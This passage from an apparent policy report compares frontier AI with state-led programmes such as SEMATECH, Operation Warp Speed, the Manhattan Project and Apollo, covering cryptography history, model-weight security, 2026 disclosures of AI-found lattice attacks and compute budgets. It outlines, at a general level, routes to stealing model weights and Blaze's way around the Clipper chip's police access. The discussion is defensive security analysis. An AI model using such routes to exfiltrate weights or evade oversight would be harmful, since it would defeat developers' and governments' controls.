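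The members paid the rest, each owing 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $20 million in sales therefore owed 5% of them, while one with $3 billion owed 0.5%. Many small firms said they couldn't afford to join. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who spent 6 to 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas.

SEMATECH tested equipment and production methods and passed the results to its members, but it could not sell chips. At first, members had exclusive licences to its knowledge for two years, and equipment makers that had used its help had to wait a year before selling the equipment to anyone else. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, though members could still get new equipment six to nine months early.

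SEMATECH did not have to deliver a product, so neither the Pentagon nor the member firms could point to a clear failure and demand their money back. A dissatisfied firm could only leave, after giving two years' notice. Three had done so by 1993, objecting that SEMATECH had turned from developing production methods to giving grants to equipment makers. Spending on projects with those makers had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years.

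To test whether SEMATECH added to private research or replaced it, the economists Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. They estimated that membership lowered this share by about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly $300 million a year based on members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

Research spending can fall without a loss of useful research. If 14 firms would each have spent $1 million testing the same machine, and SEMATECH tests it once for $1 million, total spending falls by $13 million and every firm still gets the result. Irwin and Klenow thought this kind of sharing best explained their findings. They also thought it did not justify a subsidy, because firms would have gained from sharing without one.

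In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang found serious errors in that study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. They had also reported one effect as a fall of 1.04 points, but Flamm and Wang got a fall of 0.01 from the same data. Twelve of the 71 firms didn't make chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still very imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

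They also disputed the reasoning, because sharing research can lead firms to start projects they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of basic research and $30 million of their own development to make a product that will earn each of them $80 million. Neither would start alone, because the work would cost $90 million. If they split the basic research, each pays $60 million for the whole project and makes a profit. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $120 million.

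Government funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal year 1996, and its members then paid more than they had before, so they clearly thought it was worth the money. Perhaps they would have paid the full cost from the start, making the subsidy unnecessary. But in 1987 no firm could be sure that its rivals would contribute, and the public money may have mattered most then. Irwin and Klenow list several possible causes of the American chip industry's recovery besides SEMATECH, including a cheaper dollar and a trade agreement with Japan.

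### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US defence and health departments announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme to get Covid-19 vaccines sooner. By March 2021 they had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six vaccine companies, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Officials spread the six candidates across three vaccine technologies because vaccines that work the same way may fail for the same reason.

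Backing several candidates reduces the risk that none succeeds. If each candidate had an even chance of success and the results were independent, a single candidate would fail half the time, but all six would fail only once in 64 times. The real odds were unknown, and the results were not fully independent.

Companies normally wait for trial results before they manufacture a vaccine in quantity, because they might otherwise make something they can't sell. Under Warp Speed, they began large-scale production while trials were still running, and some combined or overlapped trial phases, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. The government took on much of the financial risk by agreeing to buy doses in advance.

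Getting supplies was a harder problem. FDAnews reported that one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had normally arrived within a week. All six vaccines received priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, which put the companies' orders ahead of a supplier's other work.

Moderna and Pfizer, whose vaccines were the first two to receive authorisation, had made very different deals.

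| Term | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| Development money | $430 million in April 2020 | None |
| First order | 100 million doses, August 2020 | 100 million doses, July 2020 |
| Price per dose | $12.25, plus $3 for authorisation by 31 January 2021 | $19.50 |
| Payment | At milestones, before authorisation | On delivery, after authorisation |
| If the vaccine failed | State could end the contract but had already paid for milestones | State owed nothing |
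| Government staff in the plant | Yes | No |
| Licence for another maker if the firm stopped production | Yes | No |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |

Pfizer reached the same milestone a week before Moderna without the development money. It was a large company that did all its own manufacturing, and its German partner, BioNTech, had a grant from the German government. The money may still have been useful to Moderna, which had never brought a product to market and relied on other firms to make and bottle its vaccine. Officials told GAO that the interim payments helped Moderna with cash flow.

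Moderna's lower price is also misleading because it excludes development funding. Its first 100 million doses cost $1.53 billion, including the bonus for early authorisation. Adding the April development award brings the total to about $1.96 billion, almost exactly what Pfizer charged.

Funding development did give the government more control. The five companies other than Pfizer agreed to license their vaccine to another manufacturer if they stopped making it or went bankrupt. Officials said they couldn't get this from Pfizer because the government had not helped develop its vaccine. But the five licences were narrow, and did not apply if a company raised its price on a later contract or if the government wanted a second manufacturer to make more doses. The companies also kept nearly all the intellectual property, most of which they had developed before Warp Speed began.

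By late March 2021, three of the six vaccines had emergency authorisation. The first production orders for the other three, from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, were worth $4.6 billion. The government could cancel those orders but would have to pay for work already done. This spending insured against the leading vaccines failing, and it was small compared with the cost of a longer pandemic.

Delivery went less well. Some people GAO interviewed said states often didn't know how many doses they would get, or when. In September 2020, GAO had asked for a national distribution plan with a timetable. The companies had contracts to supply doses, but vaccinating people depended on states, pharmacies and hospitals.

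### What the cases share

In most of these programmes the government could test whether it had got what it paid for. The astronauts came back from the Moon, the capsule reached the space station, and the vaccine passed a large trial. Clear tests also made milestone payments possible. SEMATECH had no comparable test, and Flamm and Wang write that its focus shifted back and forth in its early years.

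The buyer also knew what it wanted and employed people who could judge the work. An agency can easily lose that ability. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* reports that roughly one in five NASA employees left in 2025 and that the agency now has about 14,000 civil servants, its smallest workforce since before Kennedy's 1961 speech.

When nobody knew which design would work, the government usually paid competing suppliers, as the Army had done with its uranium plants. It backed six vaccines and two crew capsules, and it wanted two makers for every military chip. For Apollo, however, NASA chose the design itself and then hired one contractor for each main part. Each additional vaccine cost the government between one and two billion dollars in 2020, while a second Moon rocket might have cost another $9 billion in 1960s money, more than NASA's budget in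 its peak year.

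## Who keeps privately held technology secret and secure?

In the United States, responsibility for keeping privately held technology secret depends mostly on where the secret came from. When the government gives a firm classified information, or pays it to produce some, the government sets the security rules and the firm applies them on its own premises. When a firm develops technology with its own money, it normally decides how well to guard it and whether to publish it. Restricted data about atomic weapons is an exception, but frontier AI developers mostly make these decisions themselves.

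### Cleared firms and cleared people

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993 so that contractors would follow one set of rules instead of a different set for each agency. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs it for most of the government and oversees roughly 12,500 private sites.

A firm can get a facility clearance only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that a contract requires access to classified information. The firm then signs a security agreement, appoints a security officer and an official to watch for insider threats, and declares its foreign ties. Its top manager also needs a clearance.

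Employees need a personal clearance (confidential, secret or top secret) and a reason to see each piece of information. Investigators look into their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, though a non-citizen with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access to material below top secret.

The rules on foreign ownership of US defence contractors depend on how much power the owner has. If a foreign investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution barring it from classified work may be enough. If it controls the company, it may have to sign a proxy agreement, which transfers its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. The owner then keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale, but has no say over the company's secrets.

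The executive order on classification allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces, pays for or controls. A developer that runs a model on a classified network must follow the rules there, but it can train its next model in another building with foreign staff and no security clearances.

### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation, but it is hard to prove how much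 they would have earned from sales.

Just over 6,000 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to government figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Some covered inventions made without government money.

The Act affects only people who apply for patents, though. AI developers protect model weights by keeping them secret, so the patent office never sees them.

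### How the government lost control of cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages unreadable to outsiders, is the closest precedent for a security technology that developed outside the state. The National Security Agency (NSA) had a near monopoly on advanced work until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a system that still protects much of the internet.

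In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to a professional society warning that publishing cryptography research could break the arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own, but MIT still stopped mailing copies of the RSA report for several months while it sought advice. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

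The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a committee of the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send their drafts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Many researchers cooperated, but the scheme could not stop someone determined to release a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

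Export controls lasted longer because they applied to sales. From 1992, US firms could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, found such a key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many to try. US firms complained that they were losing foreign customers to suppliers who could sell stronger products.

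The Clinton administration tried a different approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones:

1. The phone encrypted each call with a temporary key.
2. It also sent a copy of that key, locked with a second key unique to the chip.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key.
4. Police with legal authority could collect both halves, unlock the temporary key and listen.

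In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the police access built into the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Each call included a locked copy of its encryption key for the police, but the receiving chip checked that copy with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random values until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average. The call would then go through with strong encryption, and the police would get a useless copy of the key. Few people wanted phones with the chip, and the government was the main buyer.

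By January 2000 the US government had relaxed most of its export rules on encryption. Control failed mainly because the knowledge fitted in a short paper and other people could find it independently. British government mathematicians had worked out the main ideas in secret by 1974, but their silence delayed the public discovery by only a few years. Another reason was that banks and software companies wanted strong encryption, and the government was too small a customer to influence them. Both the export rules and the Clipper chip required firms to sell a worse product, with little in return.

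### How someone could steal a model

AI developers have a stronger reason to cooperate, because a stolen model costs them money. But the weights are hard to secure because they have to be on the machines that process customers' requests.

Limiting outgoing network traffic gives a developer's security staff a better chance of noticing the theft of a model. A model with a trillion numbers stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Copying it out takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A thief could also bribe an employee, exploit an unknown software flaw or tamper with hardware before delivery. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving researchers access.

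*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), is still the standard treatment. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
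| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would take at least five years. It would need new hardware, extreme isolation of the machines and close vetting of staff. They also thought a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies. The agencies know how the most capable attackers work and which tools they use, whereas a company sees only the attacks it detects.

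No leading developer is known to have reached SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, so it is near SL3 but falls short on insiders. Several other developers have security commitments tied to what their models can do, but outsiders can check few of them.

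Agencies have offered help more than they have set rules. The NSA unit that works with industry now has a Super Intelligence Security Center ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for the firms that had signed its voluntary Accord, including the end of the month for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The milestones CNA reported mostly concern how models behave, such as whether they enter systems unexpectedly, and none sets a level of protection against theft.

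Even if a developer protected its model's weights perfectly, a rival could still use distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. On 8 September, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale.

### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

The old dispute over publishing cryptography returned in late 2026, this time with AI models producing the results. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so the US standards institute, NIST, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, federal agencies already had to convert key exchange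 on their most important systems by the end of 2030, digital signatures on those systems by the end of 2031, and most other systems by 2035.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that unreleased Claude models had found. One described a new quantum attack on lattice problems of the kind that both standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice.

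The new attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), or 2^((log n)²) with base-2 logarithms, where n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. Ignoring constant factors, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent of 2 from 64 to 81, or by about a quarter, whereas it would double the exponent for an attack whose running time grew exponentially. The new method is therefore faster once n is large enough, but the standards keep n at 256, where the constant factors dominate. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. It expected improvements soon, though nobody knows whether they will let a real attack use fewer operations.

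Anthropic decided to publish these results and chose who saw them first. It gave them to several of the panel's members on 16 November and shared them with the US government. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's website the day before publication and set off speculation about a broken cipher. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, later asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint seems fair, since one sentence from Anthropic saying that current systems were safe would have revealed very little.

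Two days later the government issued its own warnings. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies judged, "in consultation with these technology companies", that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA warned operators of national security systems of a "significant threat" and told them to speed up the change at once. The tone differed partly because the notice had a different audience. Military equipment may stay in service for decades, and adversaries can store intercepted messages now and decrypt them later.

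Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move on the same day. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed on something important separate from Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

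Neither the agencies nor the firms have said what that was. Prince advised people to treat anything that relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, as affected. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. That would be strange advice if the agency thought RSA of that size was about to be broken. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.

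The government may have tried to influence the research itself. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays reports in the New York Times and Financial Times that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before the public warning. Under the reported request, a small team in close contact with the agency would do any further work. The New York Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the firms have confirmed or denied the request. OpenAI had reportedly already restricted such work. Its chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's models on problems that could break encryption, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

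Anthropic decided what to publish about lattices, while the firms and the agencies appear to have agreed to keep the undisclosed findings secret. No legal order has come to light. If the reports are right, the arrangement resembles the voluntary review of 1981, except that the NSA now has to persuade a few companies instead of a whole academic field. That makes agreement easier, but a foreign laboratory with a strong model could still find the same mathematics.

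Secrecy also conflicts with the review panel's call for AI developers to tell cryptographers which systems their models attacked, which ones resisted and how much effort went into each. Defenders need that information to choose replacements. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that a file of unpublished attacks is worth stealing until the replacements are in place.

### Can only a state protect the weights?

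The case for a state role is strong at SL5. A developer cannot tap foreign communications for warning of an attack, consult the government's files on foreign agents, or threaten to retaliate. A company that spends $50 million a year on security is also poorly placed to stop an opponent prepared to spend $1 billion on one theft.

But states also have a poor record. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for clearances. In 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's own hacking tools, one of which helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world the next year. Even the atomic project's strict security failed to stop the spy Klaus Fuchs. Cleared contractors have lost secrets too. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that stole data on Boeing's C-17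 military transport aircraft.

The claim is therefore too strong. State help is probably necessary to protect secrets from the best foreign intelligence services, but it doesn't guarantee security or require state ownership. Defence firms already keep government secrets in buildings they own. An AI developer could accept the same security duties while remaining privately owned, running its own daily operations and selling its products commercially.

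Foreign staff would probably be affected most. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish citizenship, and some of these people have since become Americans, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large share of top researchers. Vetting is also slow for a field where a leading model can be out of date within a year. A top-secret clearance took about eight months in early 2025.

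Compartments would slow research too, as physicists complained in the 1940s, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. They would also limit outside scrutiny, which exposed a flaw in the Clipper chip system. In 1993 five outside experts examined the chip's secret cipher at the government's invitation and found nothing wrong with it. Blaze found the flaw a year later in the system around the cipher, because he had a device to experiment on.

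A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by applying the strictest rules only to the weights. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping few copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access to them. Most researchers can work with a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy the weights, so only a small group would need the closest vetting. But this does little to protect training methods, which hundreds of employees know and can take to their next job.

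## How does frontier AI differ from earlier state-led programmes?

Frontier AI differs from the Manhattan Project and Apollo mainly because private firms fund it, own it and sell it to the public. American officials compare them despite this difference. In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (Berg and Ho, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, 2025). The Department of Energy has repeatedly made the same comparison.

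| Point | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | State | State | Mostly private firms and their investors |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium-235 and plutonium, made in state-owned plants | Rockets and spacecraft, made to order | Advanced chips and electricity, bought commercially |
| Location of expertise | Universities and industrial firms, under Army direction | NASA and its contractors | A few private developers |
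| Goal | A working bomb | A person on the Moon and back by 1970 | No agreed end point |
| Civilian market | None | None for Moon rockets | Large and growing |
| Secrecy | Whole project secret | Public programme | Products public, weights and methods secret |
| Distance to rivals | Four years ahead of the first Soviet test | Behind the Soviet Union at the start | Several US firms close together, lead over China hard to measure |

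### Source of money

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). US GDP is now $33.01 trillion a year, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), so the same share would be about $132 billion.

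After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. By the end of October the total was $720 billion to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The midpoint, $730 billion, is 2.2% of GDP ($33,010 billion), more than five times either programme's peak share.

| Spender | Spending, or its equivalent in today's economy | Share of GDP |
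|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| Four firms together, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

Each of the four firms is therefore spending about the same share of GDP as the whole Manhattan Project did at its peak, or more.

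Some of this money goes to things other than AI, and some is spent outside the United States. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, relaying the New York Times, reports that most of the four firms' spending goes to AI, but the totals don't separate out data centres abroad. Still, AI spending in the United States would have to be as little as 18% of the total to equal $132 billion. The total also leaves out other big builders such as Oracle, and it excludes salaries and electricity, both of which the Manhattan Project's figure includes.

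Private funding can run out, though. In the latest quarter those four firms and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI builder to announce a cut within six months. The firms' long contracts would delay the full effect of a cut. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations.

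State money wasn't steady either. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for both earlier programmes fell about as sharply as it had risen.

### How large a training run could a national programme fund?

Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated the largest single training run that a US national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private firms' chips and that spending would match the share of GDP that went to all of NASA at its peak. That share was 0.8%, twice what went to Apollo alone, and was equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025.

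Their calculation starts with three years of spending at that rate, of which 80% goes on hardware. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they let that figure improve by 30% a year. The chips then run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their maximum speed. A final factor of two comes from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster:

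0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

A separate estimate based on the trend in Nvidia's sales was about 3 × 10^29 operations, using the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the computing used for Grok 3. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations.

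Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this was feasible because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could direct some of that capacity to the project.

The power estimate looks optimistic. Twenty-seven million actual H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts, at 1,275 watts each including their share of the server's power. Berg and Ho reached their lower figure by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and run at 40% utilisation. More efficient chips will help, but a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic usually draws much more than 40% of its maximum power.

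The four firms are spending about as much in 2026 as this estimate budgeted for three years ($244 billion a year, or $732 billion in total). But that money is split among rival companies, and many of the chips process customers' requests rather than train models. Hardware also takes a smaller share of the spending than Berg and Ho assumed. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The money for a run of 2 × 10^29 operations now exists, but that is no evidence that anyone has carried one out.

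A national project would therefore contribute more by concentrating computing power than by adding money. Another 0.8% of GDP, or $264 billion, would raise the four firms' spending by about a third. Berg and Ho thought that pooling existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. They estimated that pooling alone would let training runs reach a given scale about a year sooner, compared with about two years for the full project. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030 without any national project.

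Extra computing power also doesn't remove the need for trial and error. Developers run smaller experiments before a large training run, and each takes time. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### Scarce inputs

The Manhattan Project had to build its own factories for uranium-235 and plutonium because nobody sold either material. An AI developer buys its chips from Nvidia or another designer and its electricity from a power company, competing with other buyers for both.

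Epoch AI's study projected that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Berg and Ho expected chips to be the tighter limit, because a government can more easily order power plants to be built or diverted than expand chip production. Both studies could be right, since only Berg and Ho assumed government help.

Events in 2026 suggest that the firms cannot buy all the capacity and components they want. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Meta attributed one increase in its forecast partly to higher component prices. Some of the extra public money would therefore raise prices rather than buy more.

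Priority access to supplies may matter more than funding for a state-led AI project. The Manhattan Project had a top "AAA" rating that put its orders ahead of others, and a modern project could use the Defense Production Act to get similar priority. But the civilian economy was already on a war footing in 1943, whereas taking chips from cloud companies today would interrupt services that ordinary businesses use every day.

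### Location of expertise

The earlier programmes also relied on outside expertise, but in their case the government brought the people together. No company was building atomic bombs in 1941, so physicists who wanted to work on one had to join the government's project. NASA also had its own engineers.

AI researchers work for firms that can build the most advanced models, and the government would have to persuade them to stay. The Cairo Review warns that a Chinese laboratory under state ownership could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. The United States faces the same risk, and researchers there can move between firms more freely. In wartime, many scientists accepted Army control because they feared a German bomb, but a peacetime project could not count on that fear.

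Expertise also moves between firms. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. An official choosing a national champion then could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Clarity of the goal

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a goal that could be stated in a sentence. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which had to make energy cheap, clean and secure at the same time. By 2008 the government had spent $118 billion on that research in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion on Apollo, but people generally consider the energy research less successful.

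Frontier AI looks more like the energy programme. Officials want faster economic growth, stronger cyber defence, safe models and a lead over China, and these aims can conflict. For example, holding a model back may make it safer but slow its use by business. There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, so "acquire artificial general intelligence" is less of a single goal than it sounds. A project could write its own test, such as finding and fixing every serious flaw in a given set of software. That would make progress easier to check but narrow the project to something much less than general intelligence.

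### Civilian market

The government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, whereas AI has many other buyers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July and found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them.

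The first chipmakers depended on government orders for several years. Frontier AI developers had civilian customers from early on, so they have much less to lose than early chipmakers did if the government takes its business elsewhere.

### Ease of secrecy

The first cost estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final cost was about fifteen times that, and the Army hid the overrun from most of Congress.

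A listed company could hardly hide an overrun like that, because it reports its spending every quarter and investors react at once. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results. Customers can also test a developer's public models themselves.

Theft is a greater danger than it was in the 1940s, however, because stolen model weights are already the finished product. When Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, their government still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, a step that had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money.

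### Distance to rivals

In the nuclear and space programmes, it was clear which country had achieved what. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but it led at first in space, with the first satellite and the first person in orbit.

AI has no single event of this kind. One model may write better software while another is better at biology, and a developer may keep its strongest model to itself. Rivals can also narrow a gap through distillation. The Cairo Review adds that heavier US control could drive customers towards openly available models, particularly Chinese ones. A technical lead would then bring the United States less influence.

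### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

People who defend the analogy can accept most of these differences and still make a serious argument that a state could control advanced AI through its inputs, much as the 1946 Act controlled fissile material. Advanced AI depends on scarce chips and on large sites that a government can find.

They can also argue that being first might matter a great deal. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If they reach that point, a developer a few months ahead could use its model to speed up its research and extend its lead. A country might then gain a decisive military advantage before anyone else could respond. Theft of the weights would destroy that lead, so a government would have reason to guard them as closely as bomb designs.

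The strength of this argument depends on whether faster research turns a small lead into a large one. Chips take time to make and experiments take time to run, so self-improvement could still be slow enough for rivals to catch up. Even if the argument is right, it mainly supports strict security and control over chips. It gives little support for having the state pay for the whole industry, which was the other main feature of the Manhattan Project.

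The first argument against comparing frontier AI to the atomic bomb is that businesses use the same AI model for legal work, medical research and software, while a bomb has one use. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity. The R Street Institute, which opposes most forms of government control, calls AI potentially the most important general-purpose technology of the era and says that state control would replace competition with political favour. Its argument about competition does not address theft, but is more persuasive about new uses, which many separate firms are more likely to find than one project.

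Private capital also weakens the analogy. The Army had to fund the atomic bomb because no company would have built it for profit, whereas AI firms have already committed more money than an Apollo-scale project would bring.

Frontier AI also has no end point after which spending could fall. The Manhattan Project could scale down after the war and Apollo after the landings. But Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so a state that took over the industry would have to keep buying new ones for as long as it wanted to stay ahead.

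### Does the analogy provoke rivals?

Some critics object that talk of an AI Manhattan Project makes a race more likely. According to the Cairo Review, this could happen because American firms warn that AI could have catastrophic military effects and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China, which gives Chinese officials reason to treat those firms as part of a national security programme. Those officials may then see every contract between a US agency and an AI developer as part of an effort to contain China, and every safety standard as a way to exclude Chinese firms. Both governments could tighten control over their own developers, and each could take the other's response as proof that it was right.

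One reply is that rivals respond to American capabilities, whatever Americans call their programmes. Soviet agents were collecting atomic secrets by 1943, before the US government acknowledged its project. China also has its own reasons to pursue AI, including economic growth and less dependence on foreign technology.

Another reply is that the nuclear comparison also includes arms control. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He has said that the new body could include China.

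These replies show that the analogy didn't start the competition, but it could still make it worse. The Cairo Review describes China's AI industry as mostly commercial, with the state steering it towards economic growth, unlike an old weapons complex. A declared American crash programme would give a strong argument to Chinese officials who want tighter military control of the industry. The risk comes more from a budget, a secret site and a stated aim of being first than from the phrase "Manhattan Project", because Beijing could not safely dismiss those as talk.

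## Which laws let the US government compel, block or seize?

US law gives the government several strong powers over AI developers, but each covers only part of what a developer does. Officials can require companies to fill government orders before commercial ones, demand information, block exports, freeze foreign-owned property and use patented inventions without permission. No statute in force gives the president a general power to take over an AI company, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills without statutory authority.

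### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

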